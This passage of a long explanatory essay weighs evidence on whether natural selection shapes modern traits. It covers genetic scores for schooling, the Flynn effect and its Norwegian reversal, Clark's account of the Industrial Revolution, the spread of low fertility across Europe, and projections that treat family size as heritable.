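While the genetic score for schooling was falling, people spent more time in education. *Genetic associations with education have increased and are patterned by socioeconomic context* compares three groups of British people. Average years of education rose from 16.51 for those born in 1946 to 17.90 for those born in 1970, an increase of about 0.2 SD per decade (SD = 2.71 years). The share with a university degree rose from 9% to 31%. These increases happened because governments and universities created more places and more families came to expect their children to take them.

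Intelligence test scores rose at about the same speed. This is the Flynn effect, named after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* cites two large meta-analyses that put the rise at about three IQ points per decade over the past century. IQ tests have an SD of 15 points, so this is also 0.2 SD per decade. The rise was not steady, and scores have since fallen in some countries, including seven in Europe.

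It is less clear what the higher results mean. *To g or Not to g* analysed the results of American children who took three versions of the same test between 1957 and 1999. Scores rose, but the gains on each part of the test were not proportional to how well that part measures general ability. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* found that results in Austria were still rising between 2005 and 2018 while the links between different abilities weakened, perhaps because people were becoming more specialised. So a gain of three points per decade means that performance on these tasks changed a great deal in a short time, but not necessarily that people became that much cleverer in general.

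### Brothers in Norway

The recent declines have revived an old worry. If people with low test scores have more children, genetic potential may have been falling all along while better schools, food and medicine hid the decline. On this view, scores are falling now because those improvements have stopped.

Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg tested this idea in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018), using military test results for nearly all Norwegian men born between 1962 and 1991. Average results rose for men born up to 1975 and fell for those born later. The study compares brothers within families. Full brothers differ genetically only by chance, so a younger brother is no more likely than an older one to inherit variants that raise results. If results fell because of which parents had the most children, the decline would appear between families but not between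 older and younger brothers in the same family.

The rise, the turning point and the fall all appeared within families. *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* (2019) describes two ways of calculating this. The first, which allowed only for birth order and birth year, found a much smaller decline within families than between them, so a genetic cause would have remained possible. The second used families whose first two children were boys and corrected for three more things: brothers of very high scorers tend to score closer to the average, the disadvantage of being born later can change over time, and more men had no test result towards the end of the period. Those men tended to have low-scoring brothers, so the true decline was larger than it first seemed. After these corrections, the trends within and between families matched.

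The strength of the conclusion therefore depends on the corrections, but separate evidence supports it. Norwegian men with low scores had fewer children than others. *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability* mentions the same finding for Swedish men born between 1951 and 1967. These findings are hard to reconcile with a genetic decline large enough to explain the fall in scores.

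The Norwegian study is consistent with the Icelandic one. Kong and colleagues estimate that the falling schooling score reduces IQ by 0.038 points per decade, or by 0.30 points per decade if their extrapolation to all variants is right. Over the 29 years of Norwegian data, that would be a loss of between 0.1 and 0.9 points, which could easily be too small to notice next to the environmental changes. Bratsberg and Rogeberg conclude only that any genetic effect was negligible during that period.

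They did not identify the environmental causes, and later research has not settled the matter. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, a review, reports suggestions that young Norwegians may do worse at arithmetic because they rely on digital tools, and worse on vocabulary because the test words are out of date. A recent study of the Norwegian armed forces attributes much of the variation to changes in the tests' properties and to specialisation. The review also says that two researchers explained a decline in Finland by differences in family size, though it is hard to see how they could separate this from environmental causes without comparing brothers. Outdated tests can't explain every decline, because Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues (2024), in *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples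 (2012–2022)*, found falling results in reasoning with figures on a test that worked the same way throughout.

"Environmental" is also broader than "cultural". As with height, it includes infections and pollution as well as things people learn from one another, such as teaching methods and technology.

### Both trends in the same units

A difference of one SD in a polygenic score corresponds to much less than one SD in the trait it predicts. A score that explains 3.74% of the variance in schooling has a correlation with schooling of √0.0374, or 0.19. If two groups' average scores differ by one SD, their expected difference in schooling is therefore only 0.19 SD, or about eight months in Iceland. The measured fall of 0.010 SD per decade in the average score amounts to 0.002 SD of schooling, or two to three days.

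For IQ, Kong and colleagues found that a score one SD higher went with 3.8 more points, so a fall of 0.010 SD is worth 0.038 points. Extrapolating to all variants multiplies this by about eight, because a more complete score would both fall faster and predict IQ better. In SDs of the trait, the changes per decade are:

| Trait | Genetic change, measured score | Genetic change, extrapolated to all variants | Observed change |
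|---|---|---|---|
| Years of schooling | −0.002 SD | −0.015 SD | about +0.2 SD |
| IQ test results | −0.003 SD | −0.02 SD | about +0.2 SD |

The genetic figures are for Iceland, the schooling figure is for Britain, and the IQ figure is an average for many countries in the 20th century. Kong and colleagues could not measure the Flynn effect in Iceland because they had IQ results from only a few years. The mismatch hardly matters, because the observed changes are at least ten times as large as the highest genetic estimates and roughly 80 to 110 times as large as the estimates from the measured score.

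The extrapolated figures are probably too high. Abdellaoui and colleagues report that newer genetic scores explain 12–16% of educational differences among Europeans, but attribute about half of that to wealth clustering in families and to people choosing partners like themselves. Genetic variants can therefore predict schooling partly because they are common in families that can afford more of it. If those variants become rarer, schooling may fall by less than the correlation implies.

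Iceland's schooling score fell quickly for a genetic change. It dropped by 0.10 SD per century, about 16 times as fast as the average rise that Akbari and colleagues found in West Eurasia over 10,000 years. At Iceland's rate, the whole 0.63 SD rise would be reversed in a little over 600 years.

But the two figures are not strictly comparable. They come from different scores, and a score that captures more of the relevant variants tends to change faster. The ancient figure is also an average over a very long interval, which usually gives a lower rate. The score may have fallen as fast as it did in Iceland during many past centuries, but a 10,000-year trend would not show this. A score based on living people may also work poorly for ancient people.

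### Negligible, or slowly adding up?

The genetic trend is almost irrelevant to forecasts of a few decades. Over 50 years, the genetic decline in Iceland would reduce average IQ by 0.2 points, or by 1.5 points on the highest estimate. Environmental changes raised scores by about three points in a typical decade of the 20th century. They can also lower scores, as they did in Norway, starting with men born after 1975. Studying schools would therefore be more useful than studying genetic trends for predicting the skills of the workforce in 2075.

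The trend may be important because it could continue for a long time. Kong and colleagues write that if it lasts for many centuries, "the impact could be profound". Over 300 years, the measured score would account for a loss of about one IQ point, and the extrapolated component for nine. A nine-point loss would matter most at the extremes. If nothing else changed, the share of people who score above 130 on today's scale would fall from 2.3% to about 0.5%. So even over centuries, the trend's importance depends largely on the extrapolation.

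It also depends on the link between the score and family size staying the same for about eleven generations, and there is little historical reason to expect that. Abdellaoui and colleagues cite a collection of about 15,000 wills, mostly from before the 20th century, in which the richest Englishmen left nearly twice as many children as the poorest. The relationship later reversed, and they think it is now becoming positive again in some rich countries. But the Institute for Family Studies' *Fertility Decline Is Broad-Based Across Education Levels* reports that American women with degrees still have fewer children at every age than other women born at the same time. In Iceland, the link between the score and family size came entirely from births to very young parents. If such births become rare, selection against the schooling score could largely stop, even if educated women keep having small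 families.

The effect of the variants would also have to stay constant, and it has already changed. In Sweden, *Raising the Floor* found that the link between the schooling score and education more than doubled between people born in the 1920s and those born in the 1980s. Abdellaoui and colleagues report that the heritability of education among European women rose from 5% for those born in 1900–1909 to 58% for those born in the 1980s, probably because schools opened up to them. When schooling depends more on genes, a given fall in the score reduces schooling by more, so a forecast that assumes a constant effect could be too low as well as too high.

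Environmental gains would also have to stop offsetting the genetic decline. In the 20th century, gains of three points per decade hid any such decline. Those gains have ended in several countries, so nobody can count on them for the next 300 years. But even on the highest estimate of the genetic loss, an environmental gain of 0.3 points per decade would cancel it.

Selection may affect differences between social groups sooner than it affects population averages. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui found that selection increased the correlation between income and 28 of the 33 scores, typically by about 16% in one generation, because it was strongest among people with low incomes. They think this could widen inequalities in health and education, but that it is too early to tell whether selection is having an important effect on the population's average traits. Their data cover only people born before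 1970, whose children are mostly adults now.

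## Historical records: the Industrial Revolution and the fall in birth rates

Before 1780, economically successful people in England tended to have larger families, and some economists think that this helped to cause the Industrial Revolution. Written records also cover the fall in European birth rates, in which people took up a habit that left them with fewer descendants. In Iceland and Britain, people whose genes favour long schooling now have slightly fewer children than others.

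### The survival of the richest

The economic historian Gregory Clark set out the best-known version of the argument in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007). He starts from Thomas Malthus's view that before about 1800 any improvement in technology led to more people rather than richer people. Such an economy has a roughly fixed number of good positions, so if rich men leave two sons each and poor men leave one, some of the rich men's sons have to move down. *Malthus and Darwin*, a draft chapter of the book, describes merchants' sons becoming petty traders and craftsmen's sons becoming labourers. Clark thinks they kept their families' patience, prudence and diligence, and that over the centuries these traits spread through the whole population.

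Clark leaves open how children acquired the traits. According to PBS, he believed and hoped that they did so through culture, but saw nothing to rule out genes. In *The Domestication of Man* (2009), he suggested that modern people may differ from their hunter-gatherer ancestors as dogs differ from wolves.

There is good evidence that the rich had more children. Clark and Cummins, in *Malthus to Modernity*, used 14,865 wills of Englishmen who died between 1500 and 1914. Among men who married before 1780, the richest tenth left an average of 4.2 surviving children and the poorest tenth left 2.4. Better survival explains only about 10% of the gap. Richer men's wives had babies at shorter intervals and until a later age, but they did not marry noticeably younger.

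Wills could mislead if poor men left some children out. *Malthus and Darwin* checks this by counting sons and daughters, since fathers were much more likely to omit a daughter than a son. The wills of 1580–1640 list 1.04 sons per daughter, against an expected 1.03, so few children can be missing. A bigger limitation is that most poor men left no will. Clark and Cummins estimate that in 1862 about 65% of high-status men left a will that went through the courts, but only 2% of men in the lowest-status group did. Men with and without wills had similar numbers of children that year, though the comparison covers only 95 men.

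Records of the king's tenants, who were mostly well off, suggest that the pattern goes back to 1250. When England's population was stable or growing, they left about 1.8 surviving sons each, nearly double the average. Dukes and their families, however, barely replaced themselves until the 18th century, and about a quarter of their deaths between 1330 and 1479 were violent. In *Genetically Capitalist?*, Clark regards it as unusual that making money, rather than success in violence, brought Englishmen more children.

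### A theory of parents who prefer education

Oded Galor and Omer Moav had already proposed a related theory. Galor and Moav (2000), in *Natural Selection and the Origin of Economic Growth*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2002, assume that parents differ in how much they value their children's education compared with the number of children. A parent's wellbeing is

u = (1 − γ) ln c + γ(ln n + β ln y)

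Here c is what the parent consumes, n is the number of children and y is the income each child will be able to earn. The weight γ is the same for everyone, but β, the concern for children's "quality", differs between families, and children inherit it unchanged.

Parents divide their time between work and children, and they must earn enough to survive. A poor parent can spend only the remaining time on children, so

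n = (1 − 1/z)/k

where z is the income from working full time, as a multiple of subsistence, and k is the share of a parent's time that each child takes up. Suppose that one family cares little about education and can earn 1.1 times subsistence. Another family has educated its members for generations and can earn 1.3 times subsistence, but spends twice as much time on each child. The educated family then has about 27% more children. Once both families are well above subsistence, each spends the same share of its time, γ, on children, and the educated family has only half as many.

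In the model, a preference for education spreads while people are poor. A better educated population improves technology faster, which makes education more valuable. Eventually even parents with little interest in education invest in it. Growth then continues even though selection begins to work against families with a stronger preference for education.

*Economic growth and evolution* simulated the model and found a long period of stagnation followed by a take-off. The theory is therefore coherent, but it relies on the very strong assumption that each child has a single parent and inherits that parent's exact preference. Real children often differ a great deal from both parents.

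Galor and Klemp tested another part of the theory using data from Quebec in the 17th and 18th centuries. As Moav explains in *Evolution and the Industrial Revolution*, they found that couples with moderate fertility had more descendants after several generations than couples with high fertility, and that these descendants were better educated. Similar findings for China and Germany, which Moav also mentions, support the mechanism but make it harder to explain why Britain industrialised first.

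### Could selection have been strong enough?

About 20 generations passed between 1250 and 1800. The breeder's equation, which multiplies the selection differential S by heritability, gives a rough estimate of how much selection could have changed a trait in that time. For example, if S were 0.1 SD for a trait such as patience and heritability were 0.3, the average would rise by 0.03 SD per generation, or 0.6 SD in total. If 2.3% of people were above some high level of patience in 1250, about 8% would be above it in 1800.

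Clark's idea is therefore arithmetically possible, but whether it is right depends on the real values. If the number of surviving children rose evenly from 2.4 in the poorest tenth of married men to 4.2 in the richest, S for wealth was about 0.17 SD. If patience affected family size only by making people richer, its S was smaller, because people also become rich through inheritance, good health and luck. It was 0.17 SD times the correlation between patience and wealth.

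That correlation may have been small. *Commentary on Clark, Gregory, A Farewell to Alms* (Bowles, 2007) reviewed modern, mostly American research and concluded that personality measures explain at most about 4% of the variation in earnings, a correlation of 0.2. The measure closest to Clark's values, impulsiveness, had no significant effect. Parents and children also resemble each other only weakly in personality, with an average correlation of 0.13. If the resemblance is entirely genetic, heritability is twice that, or 0.26.

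With these figures, the average would rise by 0.17 × 0.2 × 0.26, or about 0.009 SD per generation. Over 20 generations, it would rise by 0.18 SD, and the share of people above the high level would go from 2.3% to 3.4%. That seems far too little to transform an economy. However, personality questionnaires are crude, and we have none from medieval farmers. If several useful traits together had a correlation of 0.4 with wealth and a heritability of 0.5, the change over 20 generations would be about 0.7 SD.

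Bowles's further argument is less convincing. He calculates that with a heritability of 0.26, the correlation between a man and his great-grandson is only 0.03, so a family's traits vanish within a century. This is true of one family, but a population can still change, because the great-grandson also inherits from his seven other great-grandparents. If selection favours patience in every generation, small gains can add up even though no single ancestor has much influence.

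Clark's later work suggests that inheritance is stronger than personality tests imply. He studied 422,374 people in English family trees from 1600 to 2022 and found that social status persists for many generations, even among distant cousins. He argues that genes would produce this pattern if people usually marry partners of similar underlying ability. Abdellaoui and colleagues cite the same data as evidence that people choose partners like themselves and that status persists through large social changes. But families also pass on property, contacts and schooling. Persistent status also isn't evidence that the average person changed, because the same families could keep their high status for centuries while the population's traits remained constant.

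### What the DNA shows

Ancient DNA provides a more direct test of the genetic version. In *Genomic Evidence for Clark's Theory of the Industrial Revolution*, Piffer and Connor (2025) analysed 600 samples from England and four nearby countries, dating from the 8th to the 19th century, and found that the polygenic score for schooling rose over time. Moav considers this strong support. He also cites a rise over 10,000 years that Akbari and colleagues found in West Eurasia.

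The second result gives him little support, because the trend has been close to zero for the last 2,000 years. Even at the 10,000-year average, the score would have risen by only 0.035 SD between 1250 and 1800. Both results could be right if selection was unusually strong around the North Sea. But 600 samples spread over five countries and about 1,100 years are weak evidence of that, especially since skeletons from different centuries can come from different places or social classes. *Genetic Selection After the Black Death* compared 269 people from medieval Cambridge and found no significant difference in the schooling score before and after the plague, though a sample that small could easily miss a slow trend.

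None of this affects the version in which parents passed on their values by upbringing. But if people can learn patience and thrift, they can learn them from employers, preachers and neighbours too, and the values could spread much faster that way than through differences in family size. The large families of the rich would then explain only a small part of how these values spread.

### Why Britain, and why so suddenly?

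Clark's account is weakest at explaining where and when the Industrial Revolution began. Bowles points out that the rich had more surviving children in most pre-industrial societies with usable records, including parts of Sweden, Germany, Austria and France. Wealth also passed from parents to children at least as reliably among Kipsigis cattle herders in Kenya as in England. And if useful values spread gradually from 1250, the economy should have accelerated gradually too. Galor and Moav's model allows for a sudden acceleration because education and technology reinforce each other beyond a threshold. But it doesn't explain why Britain reached that threshold before the Netherlands, which was also rich and commercial.

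Some historians doubt that the change was sudden. *In defense of the Malthusian interpretation of history*, Clark's reply to four reviewers, includes their objection that incomes rose before 1800. Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2017), in *Clark's Malthus delusion*, argue that he misjudges English farm output because he starts from daily wages and assumes that people always worked the same number of days a year. Clark has defended his position with evidence on diets, heights and housing, which he thinks shows that medieval people were often better off than people in 1800. If his critics are right, fewer rich men's sons had to move down in society, but the rich still had more sons than the poor.

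Other explanations of the Industrial Revolution more easily account for where and when it began. Some economists emphasise institutions, especially secure property rights and limits on the power of the crown. Robert Allen argues that British wages were high and coal was cheap, so it was profitable to build machines that replaced workers. Joel Mokyr gives most of the credit to the Enlightenment, when scientists and craftsmen began to share useful knowledge. Kenneth Pomeranz stresses geography, including accessible coal and land in the Americas. These rival accounts all have critics, but the causes they propose could all change within a few generations and differed between countries.

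The strongest reason to doubt that selection was essential is how quickly other countries caught up. Japan began to industrialise in earnest after 1868 and was building its own battleships within 40 years. South Korea was poor in 1960 and rich by the end of the century. Even at the illustrative rate of 0.03 SD per generation, selection would have changed South Koreans by less than 0.05 SD in that time. North Korea started with the same population and stayed poor under different institutions.

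A defender of Clark can reply that Japan and Korea had also been settled farming societies for a very long time, so selection might have prepared their people for industry too. But if selection had prepared people in many countries, something else must explain why industry began in Britain in the late 18th century and in Korea almost 200 years later.

In England, rich men stopped having more surviving children than poor men just as industrialisation began. Clark and Cummins found that men who married after 1780 left about 3.2 surviving children, whether rich or poor. The richest third had about 1.5 fewer births per marriage than before, while the poorest third had about 0.5 more. This change in behaviour happened within a generation or two, which is too fast to be genetic, and it came roughly a century before the national birth rate fell.

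### How low birth rates spread through Europe

Europeans had long kept births down by marrying late or not at all. What was new in the 19th century was that married couples had a few children and then stopped. To find out when this began in each place, researchers at Princeton University collected records from 775 regions of 25 countries in the 1960s and 1970s. Their index of fertility within marriage is

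I_g = B / Σ(M_j × G_j)

B is the number of children born to married women, and M_j is the number of married women in age group j. G_j is the birth rate in that age group among the Hutterites, a religious community that does not limit births. An index of 0.6 means that married women had 60% as many children as Hutterite women of the same ages. The researchers dated the start of the decline in each region to the first 10% fall in the index.

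The decline began in France, rather than in England, where it should have begun if industry had caused it. French birth rates had fallen permanently before 1830, while England's did not fall by 10% until around 1890. Low fertility seems to have spread from France along lines of language. *Fertility and Modernity* (Spolaore and Wacziarg, 2021) describes a study of Belgium in which Ron Lesthaeghe matched 70 French-speaking villages with neighbouring Dutch-speaking ones that had similar economies. Fertility fell first in the French-speaking village in 62 of the 70 pairs, and on average 20 years earlier.

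Differences in schooling don't explain this. In 1880, 59% of people in French-speaking Liège and 61% in Dutch-speaking Bruges could read and write, yet fertility began to fall in Liège in 1875 and in Bruges in 1905. In Spain, Barcelona and Bilbao also had similar literacy, but fertility began to fall 60 years earlier in Barcelona. Catalan is fairly close to French, while Basque is unrelated to it.

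Spolaore and Wacziarg tested the pattern across Europe. They measured each region's linguistic distance from French by counting branches on the family tree of languages. French has ten levels of classification, and Italian shares four of them, so its distance is six. They used the languages and dialects spoken in the 18th and 19th centuries, many of which have since died out. Comparing regions within the same country, and allowing for geography, they found that birth rates began to fall about seven years later in regions three branches further from French.

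Language mattered most early on and then stopped mattering:

| Period | Average index of marital fertility | Correlation with linguistic distance from French |
|---|---|---|
| 1831–1860 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 1861–1890 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| 1891–1920 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| 1921–1950 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 1951–1970 | 0.34 | −0.07 |

The first row covers only 184 regions, so it isn't fully comparable with the others. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if language barriers delayed the new behaviour without preventing it. Spolaore and Wacziarg describe the process with a model in which each household adopts small families once enough others have done so, with socially distant households counting for less. In the simplest case, everyone in a society has adopted the new norm after

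T = 1/(1 − βd)

periods, where d is the society's distance from the innovator and β is how much distance weakens influence. If β is 1, a society at a distance of 2/3 takes three periods and one at 4/5 takes five.

### Religion, news and the beginning in France

French couples limited their families mostly by withdrawal, which people had known about since biblical times, so they did not need a new technology. They seem to have changed their minds about whether limiting their families was acceptable. In 1778 the writer Jean-Baptiste Moheau complained that people had become selfish and no longer felt a religious or civic duty to have children.

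Guillaume Blanc tested this explanation by estimating how religious each part of France was from the share of its priests who refused to accept the revolutionary government's authority over the Church in 1791. Spolaore and Wacziarg report that this measure of religiousness had a large effect on fertility 40 years later. Fertility was also lower in places with more subscribers to Diderot's *Encyclopédie*, a major source of secular ideas, even after Blanc allowed for industry, towns and literacy. Both results are consistent with this explanation, but they aren't conclusive, because devout regions may have differed from others in ways he could not measure.

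The fall in fertility can be dated more exactly in English-speaking countries. In 1877 Annie Besant and Charles Bradlaugh were tried in England for selling a cheap book about contraception, and they defended themselves partly by citing French practice. Newspapers covered the trial widely. Brian Beach and Walker Hanlon found that fertility then fell in English-speaking countries, including in regions with very different economies. An economic explanation would need a common cause that reached all of these places at about the same time.

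### The economic explanation

Many economists think that parents had fewer children because their circumstances changed. As fewer children died, couples needed fewer births to have the same number of surviving children. Education became more valuable, which gave parents a reason to spend more on each child. Gary Becker also argued that when wages rise, parents give up more income for the time they spend on children.

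Spolaore and Wacziarg found that fertility was lower in regions with more education, more towns and fewer infant deaths. Income had no significant effect in their comparison of 37 European populations. For 19th-century France, David de la Croix and Faustine Perrin found that a simple economic model explains 38% of the variation in fertility between regions and over time. That is a lot for a simple model, but most of the variation remains unexplained.

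Critics have also questioned the Princeton dates, because a minority of couples might limit their families for decades before a region's average falls by 10%. The English wills support this criticism, since they show that the rich cut their births after 1780, a change not visible in the national figures. The problem less easily explains the contrast between neighbouring villages in Belgium.

Economic and cultural causes can also depend on each other. In another part of Spolaore and Wacziarg's model, a couple chooses

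f = min{(b + σ)/c, f_max}

children. The ratio b/c is the number they would have if limiting births carried no stigma, σ is the strength of the stigma, and f_max is the number they would have without any limits. Suppose that b/c is 8, σ/c is 6 and f_max is 8. The couple has eight children. If living costs rise and b falls until b/c is 2.5, they still have eight, because the stigma is strong enough to stop them from acting on what they want. If σ/c then falls to 1, they have 3.5 on average. In such a case it would make little sense to ask whether economics or culture was the real cause, because neither change would have been enough alone.

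### A habit that spread against reproduction

The fall in birth rates is the clearest case of people adopting a behaviour that natural selection acted against. Suppose that half the couples in a country have small families and leave half as many surviving children as the rest, and that children always copy their parents. Only a third of couples in the next generation will have small families, and a fifth in the generation after that. Genes that favour small families would become rarer in the same way. Small families could become the norm only because people did not learn family size from their parents alone, as in Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's study of Italy.

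Small families could have been a good reproductive strategy if better educated children went on to have more children themselves. This may have been roughly the case in Quebec when child mortality was high. But in Galor and Moav's model the advantage disappears once incomes rise, and in 20th-century Europe most children survived whether they had one sibling or six.

Spolaore and Wacziarg's language data alone can't separate the effects of culture from those of genes, because populations with distant languages also tend to have been apart for longer and so to differ more genetically. But genes couldn't have caused the decline in birth rates, because average marital fertility fell by almost half in about four generations, against the direction of selection, and the most distant populations ended up with the same low birth rates as the rest. Genes could have influenced which people adopted the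 new behaviour first.

Television has had similar effects within one generation. Eliana La Ferrara and colleagues found that Brazilian women had fewer children after they gained access to soap operas, whose heroines mostly had few or no children.

### The children of immigrants

Neighbouring populations usually differ in wages, laws and schools as well as in culture. Researchers can hold the first three roughly constant by studying immigrants' children, who grow up in one country while their parents bring habits from many others.

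In *Culture: An Empirical Investigation of Beliefs, Work, and Fertility* (2009), Raquel Fernández and Alessandra Fogli used the 1970 US census to study women aged 30 to 40 who were born in the United States to foreign-born parents. They compared the number of children each woman had with past birth rates in the country her family came from. Women whose families came from high-fertility countries had more children, and differences in education did not account for this. The prices and laws of Italy or Mexico in 1950 could hardly have affected an American woman's choices directly, so the most likely explanation is that she had learned something about family life from her parents or their community.

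This is good evidence against the idea that local conditions explain everything. It is much weaker evidence against a genetic explanation, because daughters get both their upbringing and their DNA from their parents. Emigrants also differ from the people who stay behind, and immigrant families may live near one another, so that daughters learn from neighbours as much as from parents. Children adopted from abroad would be a better test, because they grow up with the local culture but have their birth parents' genes.

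Birth rates in the countries of origin have changed too quickly for a mainly genetic explanation to be plausible. South Korean women had about six children each in 1960 and now have fewer than one, although the population's genes have hardly changed. A researcher comparing Korean families with others might have concluded in 1960 that Koreans were naturally inclined to have many children, and might conclude the opposite today.

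## Population projections that treat family size as inherited

South Korean birth rates fell much too fast for genes to have caused the change, but genes could still influence what happens next. People who have large families despite modern life leave more descendants than everyone else. If their children inherit whatever made them want those families, birth rates should eventually recover. According to one well-known projection, this could add more than a billion people to the world's population by 2100. Critics reply that family size can run in families without birth rates recovering, and so far birth rates have kept falling.

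### Why selection on family size is so strong

Selection on most traits is weak because they have little to do with how many children people have. Among Icelandic women, a schooling score one standard deviation higher was associated with only about 3% fewer children. But family size is the same thing as reproductive success, at least where nearly all children survive.

Suppose that four couples have 0, 1, 2 and 5 children. The average is two per couple, but five of the eight children grow up in the largest family. If every child reports how many children their family has, the average answer is (1 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 5 × 5)/8 = 3.75. The difference of 1.75 children is the selection differential, S. In general,

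S = θ − f = σ²/f

where f is the average number of children, θ is the average family size that children report and σ² is the variance (the SD squared). If the average is two children and the variance is also two, S is one child, or 0.7 SD. That is more than 20 times as strong as selection on the schooling score in Iceland.

Strong selection on fertility normally removes the genetic differences it acts on, because variants that raise fertility spread until everyone has them. Collins and Page (2019), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, cite evidence that the heritability of family size was close to zero before birth rates fell. A study of Danish twins born between 1870 and 1910 found that it then rose as high as 0.4 to 0.5 among women. A strong wish for children probably made little difference when most married couples did not limit how many children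 they had. Once couples could choose, their wishes and temperaments, which are partly genetic, began to matter.

Most estimates of the heritability of family size in low-fertility countries are between 0.2 and 0.4. They come mainly from twin studies, which test whether identical twins have more similar numbers of children than non-identical twins do. Growing up in the same home generally seems to matter less than genes, although the balance can change within a few decades. The biologist Ronald Fisher made an early estimate without twins in 1930, when he found that a woman had 0.21 more children for each additional child her mother had had. He doubled that figure, because a child gets only half its DNA from its mother, and got a heritability of about 0.4.

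Mothers and daughters can differ a lot in family size even if its heritability is 0.3, because genes would then produce a correlation of only 0.15 between them. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* describes a 19th-century study of the British upper classes that found correlations between 0.04 and 0.21, depending on the sample. Selection can still have a large effect because the selection differential, S, is so large.

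Collins and Page also cite figures for Danes born in 1968–69. People with at least four siblings were 8.8% of this group but had 15.1% of its children by the end of 1994. The whole group was only about 26 then, so part of the gap may be because people from large families have children earlier.

### The projection by Collins and Page

The United Nations projects a country's total fertility rate in phases. While the rate is falling from a high level, the projection relies on how other countries' rates fell. Afterwards, the rate fluctuates around a long-term average, μ:

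f_next − μ = ρ(f − μ) + random change

Here ρ sets how slowly the rate returns to μ. Collins and Page kept the rest of the method but replaced this equation with the breeder's equation, which makes the expected change over five years

Δf = (h²/g)(θ − f)

where g is the number of five-year steps in a generation. They set g at 6 and h² at 0.3, the middle of the range of estimates.

They also assumed that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern that chance alone would produce if births were independent and equally likely for everyone. Its variance equals its average, so θ − f is always 1. With a heritability of 0.3, fertility therefore rises by 0.3/6 = 0.05 children per woman every five years. A country with a rate of 1.5 would need 60 years to get back to 2.1. It would need 90 years with a heritability of 0.2, and 45 with 0.4.

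Small steps add up to a large difference by the end of the century:

| | Standard model | With heritability |
|---|---|---|
| World fertility, 2095–2100 | 1.82 | 2.21 |
| European fertility, 2095–2100 | 1.83 | 2.46 |
| North American fertility, 2095–2100 | 1.85 | 2.67 |
| World population, 2100 | 11.3 billion | 12.4 billion |
| European population, 2100 | 660 million | about 800 million |
| North American population, 2100 | about 500 million | about 650 million |

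Collins and Page estimate a less than 5% chance that the world's population will stabilise this century. The models with and without heritability hardly differ for Africa, where most countries have yet to reach the phase in which heritability is included. The extra births would do little for pension systems. Europe would have 2.0 people of working age for each person over 65 in 2100, instead of 1.7, but the ratio of working-age people to all dependants, including children, would be 1.0 in both models.

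Because θ − f never changes in the model, fertility rises by one child per century without limit. The same equation implies that fertility should have been rising for decades in countries where it finished falling early, but in most of them it hasn't.

The projected rise in fertility also depends on the Poisson assumption. The Institute for Family Studies' *Will Evolution Undo the Demographic Transition* calls it unfortunate that Collins and Page did not use actual family sizes, but adds that research has found the Poisson pattern to be a good fit. Family sizes vary less where many couples aim for exactly two children. Suppose 15% of women have no children, 20% have one, 45% have two, 15% have three and 5% have four. The average is 1.75 and the variance is 1.09, so θ − f is 0.62. Fertility would then rise by about 0.03 per step, and getting from 1.5 to 2.1 would take nearly a century.

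Selection also may not favour the same genes for long enough for gains in family size to add up as the equation assumes. Collins and Page mention evidence that the variants that influence family size may differ between countries, and the Danish heritability estimates changed considerably within short periods. If the variants that went with large families in 1960 no longer did so in 2020, some of the earlier selection would have had no lasting effect on family size.

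### Birth rates since 2015

Collins and Page started from a world fertility rate of 2.52 in 2010–15. The United Nations now puts it at 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think that it is probably below replacement in 2026, for the first time in history, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). (Worldwide, replacement is a little above 2.1, because more children die young in poor countries.)

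Collins and Page project a falling world fertility rate until about 2060, so a fall now is consistent with their work. Rich countries that completed the fall long ago are a better test, because Collins and Page expected their rates to rise by about 0.1 in ten years. In the European Union the rate fell from 1.38 in 2023 to 1.34 in 2024, which Cyprus Mail's *EU birth rates fall to lowest level since 2001* (2026) reports is the lowest since the series began in 2001. Bulgaria had the highest rate of any member country in 2023, at only 1.81, according to Eurostat's *Fertility statistics*. In the United States the rate fell to a record low of 1.57 in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal calculation reported by To Vima.

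Some middle-income countries now have even lower fertility rates. Pielke, in *The Global Fertility Crisis is Worse than You Think*, quotes Fernández-Villaverde's figures of 1.06 for Colombia, 1.44 for Iran and 1.48 for Turkey.

Fertility sometimes recovers from low levels, but most recoveries have been brief. Ciganda, Morini and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting*, looked at the 55 countries and territories whose total fertility rate had dropped below 1.5 by 2006. In 40 of them the rate later rose by at least 0.2 from its lowest point, but 32 have since fallen back below 1.5. Much of the rise in Europe also came from changes in when women had children. When women postpone having children, the total fertility rate drops below the number they will eventually have, and it rises again when the postponement slows.

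The pattern of these changes doesn't look much like what heredity would produce. Ciganda and colleagues measured how fertility rates changed over 15-year periods starting in 1995, 2000 and 2006. On average, rates below about 1.5 rose slightly and higher ones fell. Under Collins and Page's equation, a country that had completed its fertility decline should have gained 0.15 whether it started at 1.3 or 1.8.

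None of this shows that selection on family size has stopped. Collins and Page assumed that no new influence would push birth rates down, but warned that one might. A genetic gain of 0.1 in ten years could easily have occurred while something else lowered fertility by 0.3. The data since 2015 do show that other causes can lower fertility by several times the predicted gain, so the projection was a poor guide to the first decade.

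The standard projection has also fallen. The United Nations (2024) now expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and to be about 10.2 billion in 2100. The 2100 figure is 1.1 billion below the baseline that Collins and Page used, so a few years of unexpectedly low birth rates lowered the forecast by as much as heritability had raised it. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect the peak earlier, in 2056, as Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*.

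### How a group with large families can shrink

Most arguments for a rebound rely on the idea that if even one group keeps having large families, it will eventually make up most of the population, and the average birth rate will rise to the group's level. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, show that this may not happen if some of the children leave the group.

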